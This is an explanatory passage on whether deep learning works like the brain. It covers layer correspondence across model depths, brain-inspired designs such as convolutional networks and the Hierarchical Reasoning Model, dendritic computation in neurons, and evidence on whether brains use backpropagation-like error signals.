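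Layers in the smaller and larger models matched best when they were at the same relative depth. For example, a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer about halfway up the other. If the larger model used its additional layers for new steps, its last layers should have had no good match in the smaller model. The result suggests that the larger model instead spreads a similar computation over more layers, although the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

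Liu and colleagues found a related pattern in the Pythia models, where each middle layer turned the residual stream by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They also used about 200 published training results to separate the effect of depth on loss from the effects of width and data. The part of the loss due to limited depth was roughly proportional to 1/depth, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3.

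Averaging would explain this relation. Suppose each of n layers estimates the same overall change to the stream, contributes 1/n of it, and makes an independent error. The combined error then shrinks as 1/√n. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss shrinks as 1/n. Doubling the number of layers would halve this part of the loss, even though the added layers perform no new step.

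This explanation fits poorly with the strong cooperation that Kim and Lim measured in the same model family. Kim and Lim tested dependence more directly by removing layers and observing how others changed, whereas Liu and colleagues inferred averaging from the sizes and directions of updates and from the loss. Liu and colleagues do allow for a compromise, in which layers form groups with different functions and average within each group.

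In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in artificial languages built like the random hierarchy model. The steps of the best possible method for this task are known. It works up from the observed symbols to the abstract features, then back down to the next symbol. With four levels, this takes seven steps, three up and four down, and each step uses earlier results. In transformers with eight layers, the activations of successive layers closely matched these steps in order.

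When Doshi and colleagues trained deeper transformers on the same task, the pattern across layers stayed the same but stretched over the full depth of the model. The task has only seven steps, so extra layers had no new steps to perform, though a model with too few layers would predict less well. Stretching is therefore compatible with claim (b). If a 48-layer model spread seven dependent steps over all its layers, each step would occupy about seven layers. Removing one layer might then do little harm, even though removing a whole step would do serious harm.

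The theory does not fully explain how real models behave. In the theory, the downward steps depend on one another just as the upward ones do, but Csordás and colleagues found little dependence between layers in the second half of Llama. When every sentence has the same tree structure, a transformer can combine all the downward steps in its last layer, and some of the trained models did so. But Doshi and colleagues expect natural language, where sentence structure varies, to require the full sequence of steps. Nobody knows how many steps ordinary text would require, so the theory cannot yet predict how many layers a language model needs before adding more only spreads the same computation over more layers.

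## Where did the comparison with the brain come from, and who defends it?

The claim that deep learning works like the brain is older than deep learning. When Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether machines can think, nervous systems were the only known systems that carried out complex computations, so the first AI researchers turned to brain circuits for guidance, as Ullman points out. People who make the comparison today may mean any of five things:

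- Historical inspiration: researchers took ideas from neuroscience when they designed networks.
- Similar parts: artificial units and weights work like neurons and synapses.
- A similar learning rule: networks and brains change their connections in the same way.
- Similar representations: the same input produces similar patterns of activity in both.
- Similar behaviour: both succeed on the same tasks and make the same mistakes.

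Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A pocket calculator and a person get the same answer to 7 × 8 but share no parts. Two networks with identical parts and the same learning rule can form different representations if they train on different data. And the fact that engineers took inspiration from the brain does not by itself show how a trained network works.

### Model neurons and the perceptron

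In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that turns on if the number of its active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and none of its inhibitory inputs is active. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one. Three such neurons can compute XOR: one fires for x₁ without x₂, another for x₂ without x₁, and the third fires if either of them does. McCulloch and Pitts meant this as a theory of what real nerve cells could compute. Their networks had fixed wiring, so somebody had to work out the connections in advance, as in the XOR network with relu units.

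Learning came from a different line of thought. In the 1950s, as MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* recounts, biologists were developing the idea that a link between two neurons grows stronger if the cells communicate frequently. In its simplest form:

change in weight = step size × activity of the sending neuron × activity of the receiving neuron.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which became public in 1958, used an error instead of the receiving neuron's activity:

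change in weight = step size × input × (correct answer − output).

The perceptron's learning rule changes nothing if the output is correct, and raises the weights of all active inputs if the output is 0 and should have been 1. The perceptron had a middle layer of units with random connections to light sensors, but the rule trained only the weights leading to the output. Its features were therefore fixed, and it did not learn representations in Chollet's sense.

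The New York Times reported in July 1958 that the US Navy, which funded the perceptron, expected it one day to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In the demonstration that prompted the story, a computer learned to tell left from right after about 50 attempts.

### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

Of the networks used in deep learning, convolutional networks draw most clearly on neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to lines of a particular orientation. They later distinguished simple cells, which respond to a line only in one place, from complex cells, which respond to it anywhere in a small region, and suggested that complex cells combine the outputs of simple ones. Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the Neocognitron (1980), whose layers alternate between units that detect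 a pattern and units that tolerate small shifts in its position.

Yann LeCun and colleagues used a similar layout in 1989 to read handwritten digits, but trained it with backpropagation, which the Neocognitron did not use. LeCun (2024) recalls in *Will Learning Machines Take Over the World?* that banks in the United States and Europe later used such networks to read cheques.

The layout also has a justification that does not involve the brain. A detector of 5 by 5 pixels fits into a picture of 28 by 28 pixels at 576 positions. If each position had its own weights and offset, the network would have 14,976 numbers to learn. If all positions share one detector, it has only 26, and a pattern learned in one corner of the picture is also recognised in the others. The idea came from the brain, but these two advantages better explain why it works.

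### Parts with other origins

Backpropagation applies a rule from calculus. Normalisation, another standard part, rescales activations so that they stay in a range where training is stable. A common version is

normalised x = x ÷ √(average of the squared entries of x).

Normalisation turns both (1, 7) and (10, 70) into (0.2, 1.4), for example. Neuroscientists describe a related operation in the visual cortex, but engineers adopted normalisation because it made deep networks easier to train.

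Attention sounds like a loan from psychology. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, trace its rise to work on language, first in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory and then in the paper that introduced the transformer. For each word, the network computes a score for every word it may draw on, and converts the scores into shares:

share of word j = e^(score of j) ÷ sum over all the words of e^(score).

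Scores of 2 and 0 give shares of 0.88 and 0.12, which the network uses as weights when it averages information from the words. The calculation doesn't depend on how people or animals attend to things.

Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, lists attention, neuron-like units, nonlinear activation and the hierarchy of the visual system among the features that deep learning took from the brain, and concludes that most breakthroughs in AI were "somewhat inspired by aspects of the brain". Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, argues instead that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

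The disagreement depends partly on what counts as borrowing. Attention qualifies if a resemblance is enough, but probably not if somebody must have taken a specific finding about the brain and built it into a network, as happened with the convolutional layout. Etter also acknowledges a long history of failed attempts to build neuroscience into AI, and suggests that these failures often reflect how little anyone understands about the brain's computations. That may be true, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because only the successes then count as evidence.

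### Why critics object to the phrase

In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, LeCun named "It works just like the brain" as his least favourite description of deep learning. He said that this description gives the field an "aura of magic", which leads to hype, and that AI had already gone through several "winters" because people had promised things they could not deliver. Like Chollet, LeCun accepts that the brain provided some inspiration. But he said that many components came from theory, intuition or experiment, and he preferred to speak of "units" rather than "neurons".

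LeCun's 2024 article in a science journal for children says that neural networks "mimic the brain to produce intelligent behavior". It also describes learning to imitate the way the brain learns as a big breakthrough. LeCun is the only named author, but the wording may not be his, because the acknowledgements thank Or Raphael for co-authoring the article and conducting the interview it is based on. The rest of the article supports a much weaker claim. It explains that the visual cortex inspired the layout of convolutional networks and that backpropagation trains them, but it gives no evidence that brains use backpropagation.

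In his Collège de France lecture *L'apprentissage Profond*, LeCun (2016) compared AI with early aviation. Birds and bats showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, as the brain shows that intelligence is possible. The French engineer Clément Ader copied the bat. His machine left the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew, but he never achieved controlled flight. LeCun advised drawing inspiration from the brain without copying it.

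Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is more severe. When Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, interviewed him, he called it "patently false" that deep learning makes use of an understanding of how the brain works. He described the artificial neuron as a cartoon, with no spikes and no dendrites (the branches on which a nerve cell receives signals). It is a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function, and statisticians had been using the same thing since the 1950s under the name of logistic regression:

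probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

A bank might use this formula to estimate how likely a loan is to go unpaid, given the customer's income and debts, and nobody would think the bank was simulating a nerve cell. Jordan added that backpropagation, the algorithm behind most of the progress, was a step away from neural realism. But he would not ban the metaphor, because in the early 1980s the picture of a highly parallel brain helped computer scientists think beyond machines that carry out one instruction at a time.

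The example of logistic regression shows that people can derive and understand the formula without reference to the brain. It does not show that neurons compute something else, since one formula can describe two very different things. Jordan finds it "pretty clear" that the brain does not do anything like backpropagation, yet he says that we have "precious little idea" how it does learn. The second remark is a reason to leave open whether the brain uses something like backpropagation. It also counts against citing the brain to explain why deep learning works, because we would be relying on a mechanism we don't understand.

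### What the defenders claim

Few defenders claim all five kinds of likeness, and LeCun could agree with nearly all of one defense, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, 2017). It calls the human brain the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and recommends neuroscience as a source of new algorithms that complements mathematics and logic.

Geoffrey Hinton defends the comparison for how language models represent meaning, but not for how they learn. In a 2024 lecture at Oxford, he argued that language models understand text in much the same way as people do, by turning words into features and letting these features interact. He traced the models back to a small network he built in 1985 as a theory of how people represent the meanings of words. However, after leaving Google in 2023, he said that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than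 the brain's, because language models store far more facts than a person does in far fewer connections.

In 2020, Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued that the brain and deep networks probably share a learning strategy, which they called "direct fit". A network with a huge number of weights can fit a dense sample of real-world examples without discovering any simple rule behind them, then handle new cases by interpolating between old ones. Evolution also fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding them. Since the brain has an enormous number of synapses and a lifetime of rich experience, they concluded that it probably learns by direct fit too, and that neuroscientists should not expect to find neat, readable rules inside it.

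Hasson and colleagues accept that the main limit of learning by direct fit is poor extrapolation. A flexible curve fitted to thousands of points between 0 and 10 will predict well at 4.37 but may be useless at 20. A more serious problem for the comparison is that direct fit is not specific to deep networks. Kernel methods with fixed features also interpolate between examples, so a brain that learned by direct fit could be as much like a kernel method as like a deep network.

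The most developed defence comes from neuroscience. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) report that many researchers are excited that deep networks could serve as theories of perception, thought and action, partly because the networks learn their computations from experience. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, describe a method for developing such theories. Researchers build a network from four ingredients (an architecture, training data, a loss and a learning rule), compare it with recordings of brain activity and with behaviour, then change one ingredient and compare again. If adding feedback connections alone improved the match, this would be evidence that feedback matters for what the brain is doing.

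Doerig and colleagues use neural networks to state theories of the brain precisely enough to be tested, without claiming that today's networks work like brains. They don't want to copy every detail of the brain, because a perfect replica would explain a brain no better than one person's brain explains another's. They answer the objection that networks often behave in inhuman ways with a point from the philosophy of science. A failed prediction shows that there is an error somewhere among the theory and the further assumptions behind the prediction, but not where. For example, when planets strayed from the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet.

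One objection is that this protects the programme from any bad result. Doerig and colleagues answer with a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A programme should keep producing new predictions, some of which come true, and it is failing when it only patches up old ones. They judge their own programme "highly progressive" by this standard, though scientists outside it might judge more strictly. Their claim is about how useful networks are for understanding brains, so someone could accept it in full and still think that the brain explains nothing about why the networks work.

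### Testing a brain-inspired design

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model provides a rare test of whether inspiration from the brain explains a network's performance, because other researchers have taken its design apart. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based it on the observation that higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones and send signals back to them. The model has a fast module for details and a slow one for planning, each with its own state:

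fast state ← fast module(fast state, slow state, input), at every step

slow state ← slow module(slow state, fast state), once every few steps.

An output layer computes the answer from the slow state. The model then repeats the whole pass, up to 16 times, starting each time from the states the previous pass produced. Training applies a loss after every pass. Both modules consist of the same transformer blocks, with refinements from current language models, so the model resembles the brain only in how its parts are arranged.

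With 27 million weights, the model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles Chollet devised in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high had scored 34.5%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested the model on hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on those puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

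ARC Prize also replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of the brain-inspired version, even though the latter used more computation. Repeating the pass mattered much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and using eight doubled the one-pass score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when it ran only one pass at test time.

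The brain may still have contributed something. Wang and colleagues also gave a biological reason for the repeated training signal, which is that rhythms in the brain regulate when it learns. But ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, an earlier design, already had a similar refinement loop, so finding the loop did not require the biology.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological reasoning. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network to update both states, and she treats the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as working notes. It solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 55.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Wang and colleagues had backpropagated errors through only the last step of each module, partly because this seemed more plausible for a brain. In an ablation with that shortcut, the Tiny Recursive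 Model solved only 56.5%, about 31 points less than with backpropagation through a full cycle of steps.

Two later studies simplified the design. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared separate modules with a shared one at the same total number of weights. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on simulating the Game of Life, and arithmetic showed almost no difference. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merged the two states into one.

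| Model | Networks | States | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 40.3 | 5 |
| Jolicoeur-Martineau | 1 | 2 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 59.5 | 11.7 |
| Glass and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 50.0 | 8.3 |

All these scores are for public puzzles. The table shows that a model can score high without the hierarchy, but the models differ in training as well as design, so we can't conclude that removing the hierarchy caused the gains.

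Wang and colleagues had offered a second kind of evidence, a comparison with the mouse cortex. They measured how many directions a state really varies in, using the participation ratio:

(sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances).

The measure is 10 when ten directions have equal variance and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. After training on Sudoku, the slow state scored 90 and the fast state 30, while in an untrained model both were near 41. The trained model's ratio of about 3 is similar to the ratio of 2.25 between high and low areas of the mouse cortex. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational. There may also be a simpler explanation. If the slow state holds the current answer, as Jolicoeur-Martineau argues, it has to vary a lot because every puzzle has a different solution.

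One of the borrowed principles has held up better than the rest. The single state in the model by Glass and colleagues still works at several speeds, since each of its numbers follows

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network output,

with a different rate a, from 1 for the fastest down to 1/49 for the slowest. Only the slower half feeds into the answer. On the hard Sudoku puzzles this model solved 91.2%. With one rate for all the numbers it solved 81.9%, and with no averaging at all 55.0%, although it then got 99.3% of its training puzzles right. Glass and colleagues therefore see the slow averages mainly as a protection against memorising the training data. They also point out that mixing several speeds is a classical idea in the engineering of recurrent networks.

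## Do artificial neurons compute and learn like biological ones?

Michael Jordan has complained that artificial neurons have no spikes and no dendrites. The complaint would matter little if a biological neuron still just computed a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function, and neuroscientists have made progress on finding out whether it does. They have also begun to look in living animals for the kind of error signal that backpropagation relies on, which bears on whether brains and artificial networks share a learning rule.

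### What a nerve cell does with its inputs

A relu unit turns its current inputs into a number and keeps nothing for later. A nerve cell builds up voltage over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell sends out a brief electrical pulse, the spike, and the voltage resets. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, give the usual simplified equation:

time constant × rate of change of voltage = −(voltage − resting voltage) + resistance × input current.

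Suppose a cell has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 10 millivolts above rest, and each input adds 6 millivolts. Two simultaneous inputs add 12 millivolts, and the cell fires. If the second input arrives 20 milliseconds after the first, only 2.2 of the first 6 millivolts remain, so the total is 8.2 and the cell does not fire. An artificial unit's activation is best compared to a cell's firing rate, which leaves out this timing.

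The equation still treats the cell as a single point. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have a branching tree of dendrites that receives thousands of inputs through connections called synapses. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews the evidence that these branches, which biologists long regarded as passive cables, are active. One kind of local event, the NMDA spike, needs both a chemical signal from another cell and a voltage that nearby inputs have already raised. It spreads only about 30 micrometres along a branch and lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds, so it detects inputs that arrive close together in space and time. Calcium spikes near the top of the tree spread much further and can make the whole cell fire a burst.

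This lets a cell compute functions that a weighted sum with a threshold cannot. For example, a cell might have inputs 1 and 2 on one branch and inputs 3 and 4 on another, with each branch responding only when both of its inputs are active. The cell then fires for the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4), but not for (1, 3) or (2, 4). No weighted sum with a threshold can do this, because the sums for the first two pairs add up to the same total as the sums for the last two, so the first two can't both exceed the threshold while the last two both fall below it. XOR is impossible for the same reason, yet Hu, Glatz and Palmer report that a single dendritic branch of a human cortical neuron can compute it.

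Most of this evidence came from brain slices and cells in dishes. In July 2026, Attila Losonczy's team published recordings from single neurons in the hippocampus of mice running through virtual environments. As Halilovic reports in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, the dendrites mostly matched the cell body in familiar surroundings. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did, and when a reward moved, some kept traces of the old activity after the cell body had adjusted. People's Daily Online's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) describes another study in Science, which found that single neurons compare what an animal senses with the rule it is following.

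### How many units does it take to imitate one neuron?

Beniaguev and colleagues measured how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce the behavior of one neuron. Nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a real cell, so they used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. (Cortical layers are sheets of tissue numbered from the surface, whereas a network's layers are steps of a computation.) They then trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, what the simulated cell would do. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the networks needed five to eight layers. They had up to 256 units per layer, and most needed about 1,000 units in total, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). Beniaguev had expected three or four layers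 to be enough.

When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it. Much of the cell's complexity therefore comes from local events in the dendrites.

The exact number of layers is less informative. The preprint by Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used seven, but *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that four worked nearly as well. A single very wide layer might also work in principle, though it would probably need far more training data. The number of weights is no better a measure of complexity. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million, while a four-layer one in the later paper has 31 million, mainly because it divides time more finely. These networks also imitate a model of a neuron, and a real neuron may be more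 complex than both the networks and that model.

A newer measure avoids counting layers. It keeps the imitating network fixed, at three layers with a width of 128, and asks how badly it does. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page where Ido Aizenbud and colleagues share their networks, gives the formula:

complexity index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a moment when the neuron spikes than to one when it does not. If the network predicts a neuron with an AUC of 0.99, the neuron's index is 0.5, and if the AUC is only 0.9, the index is 1. *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), which also uses simulated neurons, reports that by this kind of measurement human cortical neurons can carry out significantly more complex computations than those of other mammals.

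*What can a neuron compute* (2026) uses a deep network that accurately imitates a neuron. Backpropagation through the network shows how each synapse affects the output, and the paper uses this to adjust the strengths and positions of the synapses on a simulated rat neuron. With the right settings, that one neuron could classify images and sounds, compute XOR, and tell whether the number of ones among ten inputs was odd or even. However, an outside algorithm found the settings, so the result leaves open whether a neuron could learn to do these tasks by itself.

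So one artificial unit is a poor model of a neuron, but a small network of units can be a fairly good one. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggested to Quanta Magazine that an image network with 50 layers might correspond to ten real neurons in a row. Segev would like engineers to replace each simple unit with a deep miniature network, but the neuroscientist Anthony Zador considers it an open question whether this would help. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue that brains need dendrites for learning. They reason that if ordinary networks can imitate dendrites, then enough simple units could compute anything that dendrites let a brain compute.

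### Fixed signs, feedback and amounts of data

An artificial weight can change sign during training, whereas biological neurons are typically either excitatory or inhibitory from early development, and their synapses cannot switch. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, imposed this rule on a three-layer network that read handwritten digits, giving it separate excitatory and inhibitory units. After training with backpropagation, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network, but without any inhibitory units it did much worse. A network can therefore work around the constraint of fixed signs, at least on this task.

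The cortex also has dense connections from higher areas back to lower ones, which carry signals all the time. An ordinary image classifier sends activations only forward when it processes a picture. Tugsbayar et al. (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences during audiovisual integration*, added feedback that adjusts how strongly units respond, and otherwise identical networks then behaved differently. In a network whose connections followed those of the human brain, the feedback produced a flexible preference for visual information similar to people's.

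Brains also seem to learn from far less data. The language model Pythia-1.4B had to train on about 2.1 billion tokens before its layers began to work together more closely. If four tokens make three words, a person who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 60 years to hear that much. The digit reader went through 60,000 pictures five times, whereas Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that can change connections in the brain after one event.

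The counts are not directly comparable, because a child also sees and touches things, and evolution has shaped the brain's initial wiring. A difference in the amount of data needed also does not prove a difference in learning rule. In the random hierarchy model, gradient descent needed far fewer examples to train a deep network than a shallow one, so how much data a rule needs can depend on the architecture.

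### Why backpropagation looked impossible in a brain

The learning rule has to solve the credit assignment problem: which connections should change, and in which direction? In the two-weight network y = w₂·relu(w₁·x), the slope for w₁ is x times the output error times w₂, as long as the hidden unit is active. A computer has all three numbers in memory. A synapse has only what reaches it. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who in 1989 was among the early critics of backpropagation as a model of learning in the brain. The standard objections are these:

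- Feedback would need copies of the forward weights. The weight w₂ belongs to a synapse on the next cell, and signals travel through that synapse in one direction only. A separate feedback connection would have to have the same strength, and keep it as w₂ changes. This is the weight transport problem.
- Each update would need information that is not available locally. The output error arises in a different part of the brain, possibly several stages away, yet it has to reach the right synapse in a form that fits that synapse.
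- Forward and backward phases would have to alternate. The network first computes its output, then sends errors back while the activations from the first phase wait in storage. Neurons send and receive signals in both directions continuously, and by the time an error came back, the cell's activity might already reflect something else.

A brain could avoid all this with the much simpler Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together and uses only local information. Galloni and colleagues tried it in their digit network with no feedback between layers. The hidden units became selective, but many resembled the average picture of a digit, and some responded to several digits. The network classified poorly because nothing had steered the lower layers towards features useful for classification.

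Another option is to broadcast a reward signal, such as a release of dopamine, to many cells at once:

change in weight = step size × activity of sender × activity of receiver × reward signal.

Learning from one reward signal shared by all neurons works, but slowly. If half the neurons should become more active and the other half less, the shared signal doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The right change for each neuron emerges only over many trials, as random fluctuations in its activity coincide with more or less reward. Backpropagation instead computes a separate error for each unit.

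### Learning without copied weights

The weight transport problem turned out to be less severe than it looked. In feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights adapt to them. To see how this can work, drop relu from the two-weight network, so that y = w₂w₁x, and take x = 1 and a target of 1. Replace w₂ in the backward pass with a fixed number b = −0.5, which has the wrong sign. With very small steps, the sum w₂ + w₁² then stays constant, and training runs as follows:

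| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| w₁ has changed sign | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| w₂ reaches zero | −0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| End | −1.25 | −0.80 | 1 |

At first the wrong feedback moves w₁ in the wrong direction and the output gets worse. But w₂ is updated correctly throughout, since its update depends only on the hidden activation and the output error. Once the hidden activation is negative, w₂ falls too, until it has the same sign as b. From then on the feedback moves w₁ in the right direction, and the output reaches the target.

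Other methods let the feedback weights learn the forward ones. Suppose a cell's voltage contains a little random noise, and the cell connects to a second cell with a weight of 0.5. Half of the noise then reaches the second cell. If the second cell sends a signal back, the average product of the noise and the returning signal is proportional to 0.5, so a feedback synapse can recover the weight without direct access to it. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a version for spiking neurons, which uses random fluctuations in their activity to align synapses that are far apart.

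Dendrites offer a way to deal with the other two objections. In cortical pyramidal cells, inputs from the senses arrive mainly near the cell body, while feedback from other areas arrives mainly at the far end of the tree, on the apical dendrites. A cell could therefore handle both at once in different places. Galloni and colleagues built this into their digit network with a method they call dendritic target propagation:

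1. While the network looks at a picture, the apical dendrites receive excitation from the layer above. Inhibitory cells nearby learn to cancel it, so that the sum is close to zero.
2. A teaching signal nudges the output cells towards the correct answer.
3. The excitation from above changes, but the inhibition does not follow completely. If excitation was 3 and inhibition −3, and excitation now rises to 3.4, then 0.4 is left over.
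4. The remainder is the cell's own error signal. It changes the strength of the incoming synapses and also nudges the cell's activity, which passes the signal on to the layer below.

Each synapse can now be adjusted using only information available in its own cell. The network learned to classify digits accurately, and the method still worked when the feedback weights started out independent of the forward weights and had to be learned. However, the simulation let the network settle before applying the teaching signal, so these steps still happened in sequence, even though the cells no longer switched between two modes.

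Whether such methods can train large networks is much less certain. Al Mubasher and Awad reviewed a wide range of architectures and learning rules and found that the largest demonstrated systems still rely on backpropagation or its close relatives. They attribute this partly to hardware, since today's chips are built for large batches of dense arithmetic and handle scattered local updates badly. Poor results on such chips are therefore weak evidence about what a brain could do. Still, nobody has shown that a biologically realistic rule can do what backpropagation does in a modern language model.

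### Opposite error signals in mouse dendrites

These replies all concern what could happen in a brain. To test whether individual neurons actually receive their own teaching signals, an experimenter has to know which neurons should become more active and which less. In ordinary learning, such as learning the piano, researchers can watch the brain change, but nobody knows which cells the improvement depends on.

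Mark Harnett's group at MIT got around this by deciding what the neurons would control. Their study appeared in Nature in February 2026, and the figures here are from the preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers picked eight or ten layer-5 pyramidal cells in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex and divided them at random into two equal groups. A computer turned their activity into the angle of a striped pattern on a screen:

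signal = average activity of the plus group − average activity of the minus group.

A higher signal turned the pattern towards 90 degrees, in steps of 15. If the mouse got it there within 28 seconds, it received a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the mouse would succeed about half the time by chance. Six mice trained for 14 days, and their success rate averaged 63% in the first eight days and 80% in the last six. The plus group's activity held steady while the minus group's fell. The two groups were mixed in the same patch of cortex and had started equally active, so a general rise or fall in activity could not have produced this difference.

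A microscope recorded each cell at two heights, close to the cell body and far up the dendrite. The two signals nearly always rose together, but not by the same amount. The researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the size of the dendritic signal from the one near the cell body, and studied what was left:

residual = actual dendritic signal − dendritic signal predicted from the cell body.

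A positive residual means that the dendrite was more active than the cell's own output would suggest. If the brain broadcast one error signal to everyone, the residuals of both groups should rise and fall together. If each neuron received a signal suited to its role, they should move in opposite directions, and they did:

| Average residual, in standard deviations | Error falling | Error rising |
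|---|---|---|
| Plus group | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| Minus group | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between single events, but the pattern appeared in all six mice. Because activity in the plus group itself reduces the error, the pattern could have been a side effect of the task. The residual is designed to exclude this, since it is uncorrelated with activity near the cell body. The pattern also remained when Francioni and colleagues used only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period. Together, the residuals of all recorded cells weakly predicted whether a trial would succeed. A simple classifier that used only the last two seconds before the outcome was right 57% of the time, compared with 49% when the labels were shuffled.

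To test whether learning depends on these signals, the researchers used light in a second set of mice to activate inhibitory cells near the surface of the cortex, which suppress the apical dendrites. With the light on, the difference between the groups disappeared and the mice did not learn. Late in training, they succeeded in 56% of trials, not clearly above chance, and earned 1.9 rewards a minute, half as many as the other mice.

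The light also reduced the rate of activity near the cell body by almost 80%. Francioni and colleagues allowed for this by setting the target from recordings made with the light on, so the quieter neurons could still reach it. But the mice may still have failed to learn because their neurons were so quiet, rather than because the dendrites lacked an error signal.

MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences quotes Harnett as calling the result the first biological evidence that learning from neuron-specific signals takes place in the cortex. That description is fair, with the emphasis on "neuron-specific". An important difference from backpropagation is that the signals followed changes in the error, not the error itself. With the pattern at 45 degrees, backpropagation would signal the plus group to be more active whether the pattern had just come from 30 degrees or from 60, but in the mice the residuals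 differed between these two cases.

Francioni and colleagues do not know where the signals come from. Higher cortical areas, chemical messengers such as dopamine and local circuits are all candidates. It is also unclear how much the signals change synapses rather than influence the cell's activity at that moment. The task did not require errors to travel far, because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, which makes them comparable to output units. Credit assignment is harder for cells that affect the outcome only through other cells. Some neighbouring neurons whose activity was correlated with that of one of the two groups showed the same pattern of residuals, but the researchers did not trace an error from one stage of processing to the next.

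### A circuit that could pass errors back

*'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) proposes how the cortex might implement backpropagation. In many species, some neurons respond when a stimulus differs from what the animal expected, and in the cortex these are often pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. In the model, each cortical area has representation neurons in layer 5, which carry information about the stimulus through the network, and error neurons in layers 2 and 3, which carry errors in the opposite direction.

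Each error neuron receives errors from another area on one part of its dendrites and the activity of nearby representation neurons on another. It multiplies the two, much as the backward pass multiplies an incoming error by the slope of a unit's nonlinear function, and sends the result to nearby representation neurons. Their synapses change in proportion to this error and to their own input. Errors and activity are both transmitted continuously. A neuron's output depends on how fast its voltage is changing as well as on the voltage itself, which compensates for the delay that every cell adds.

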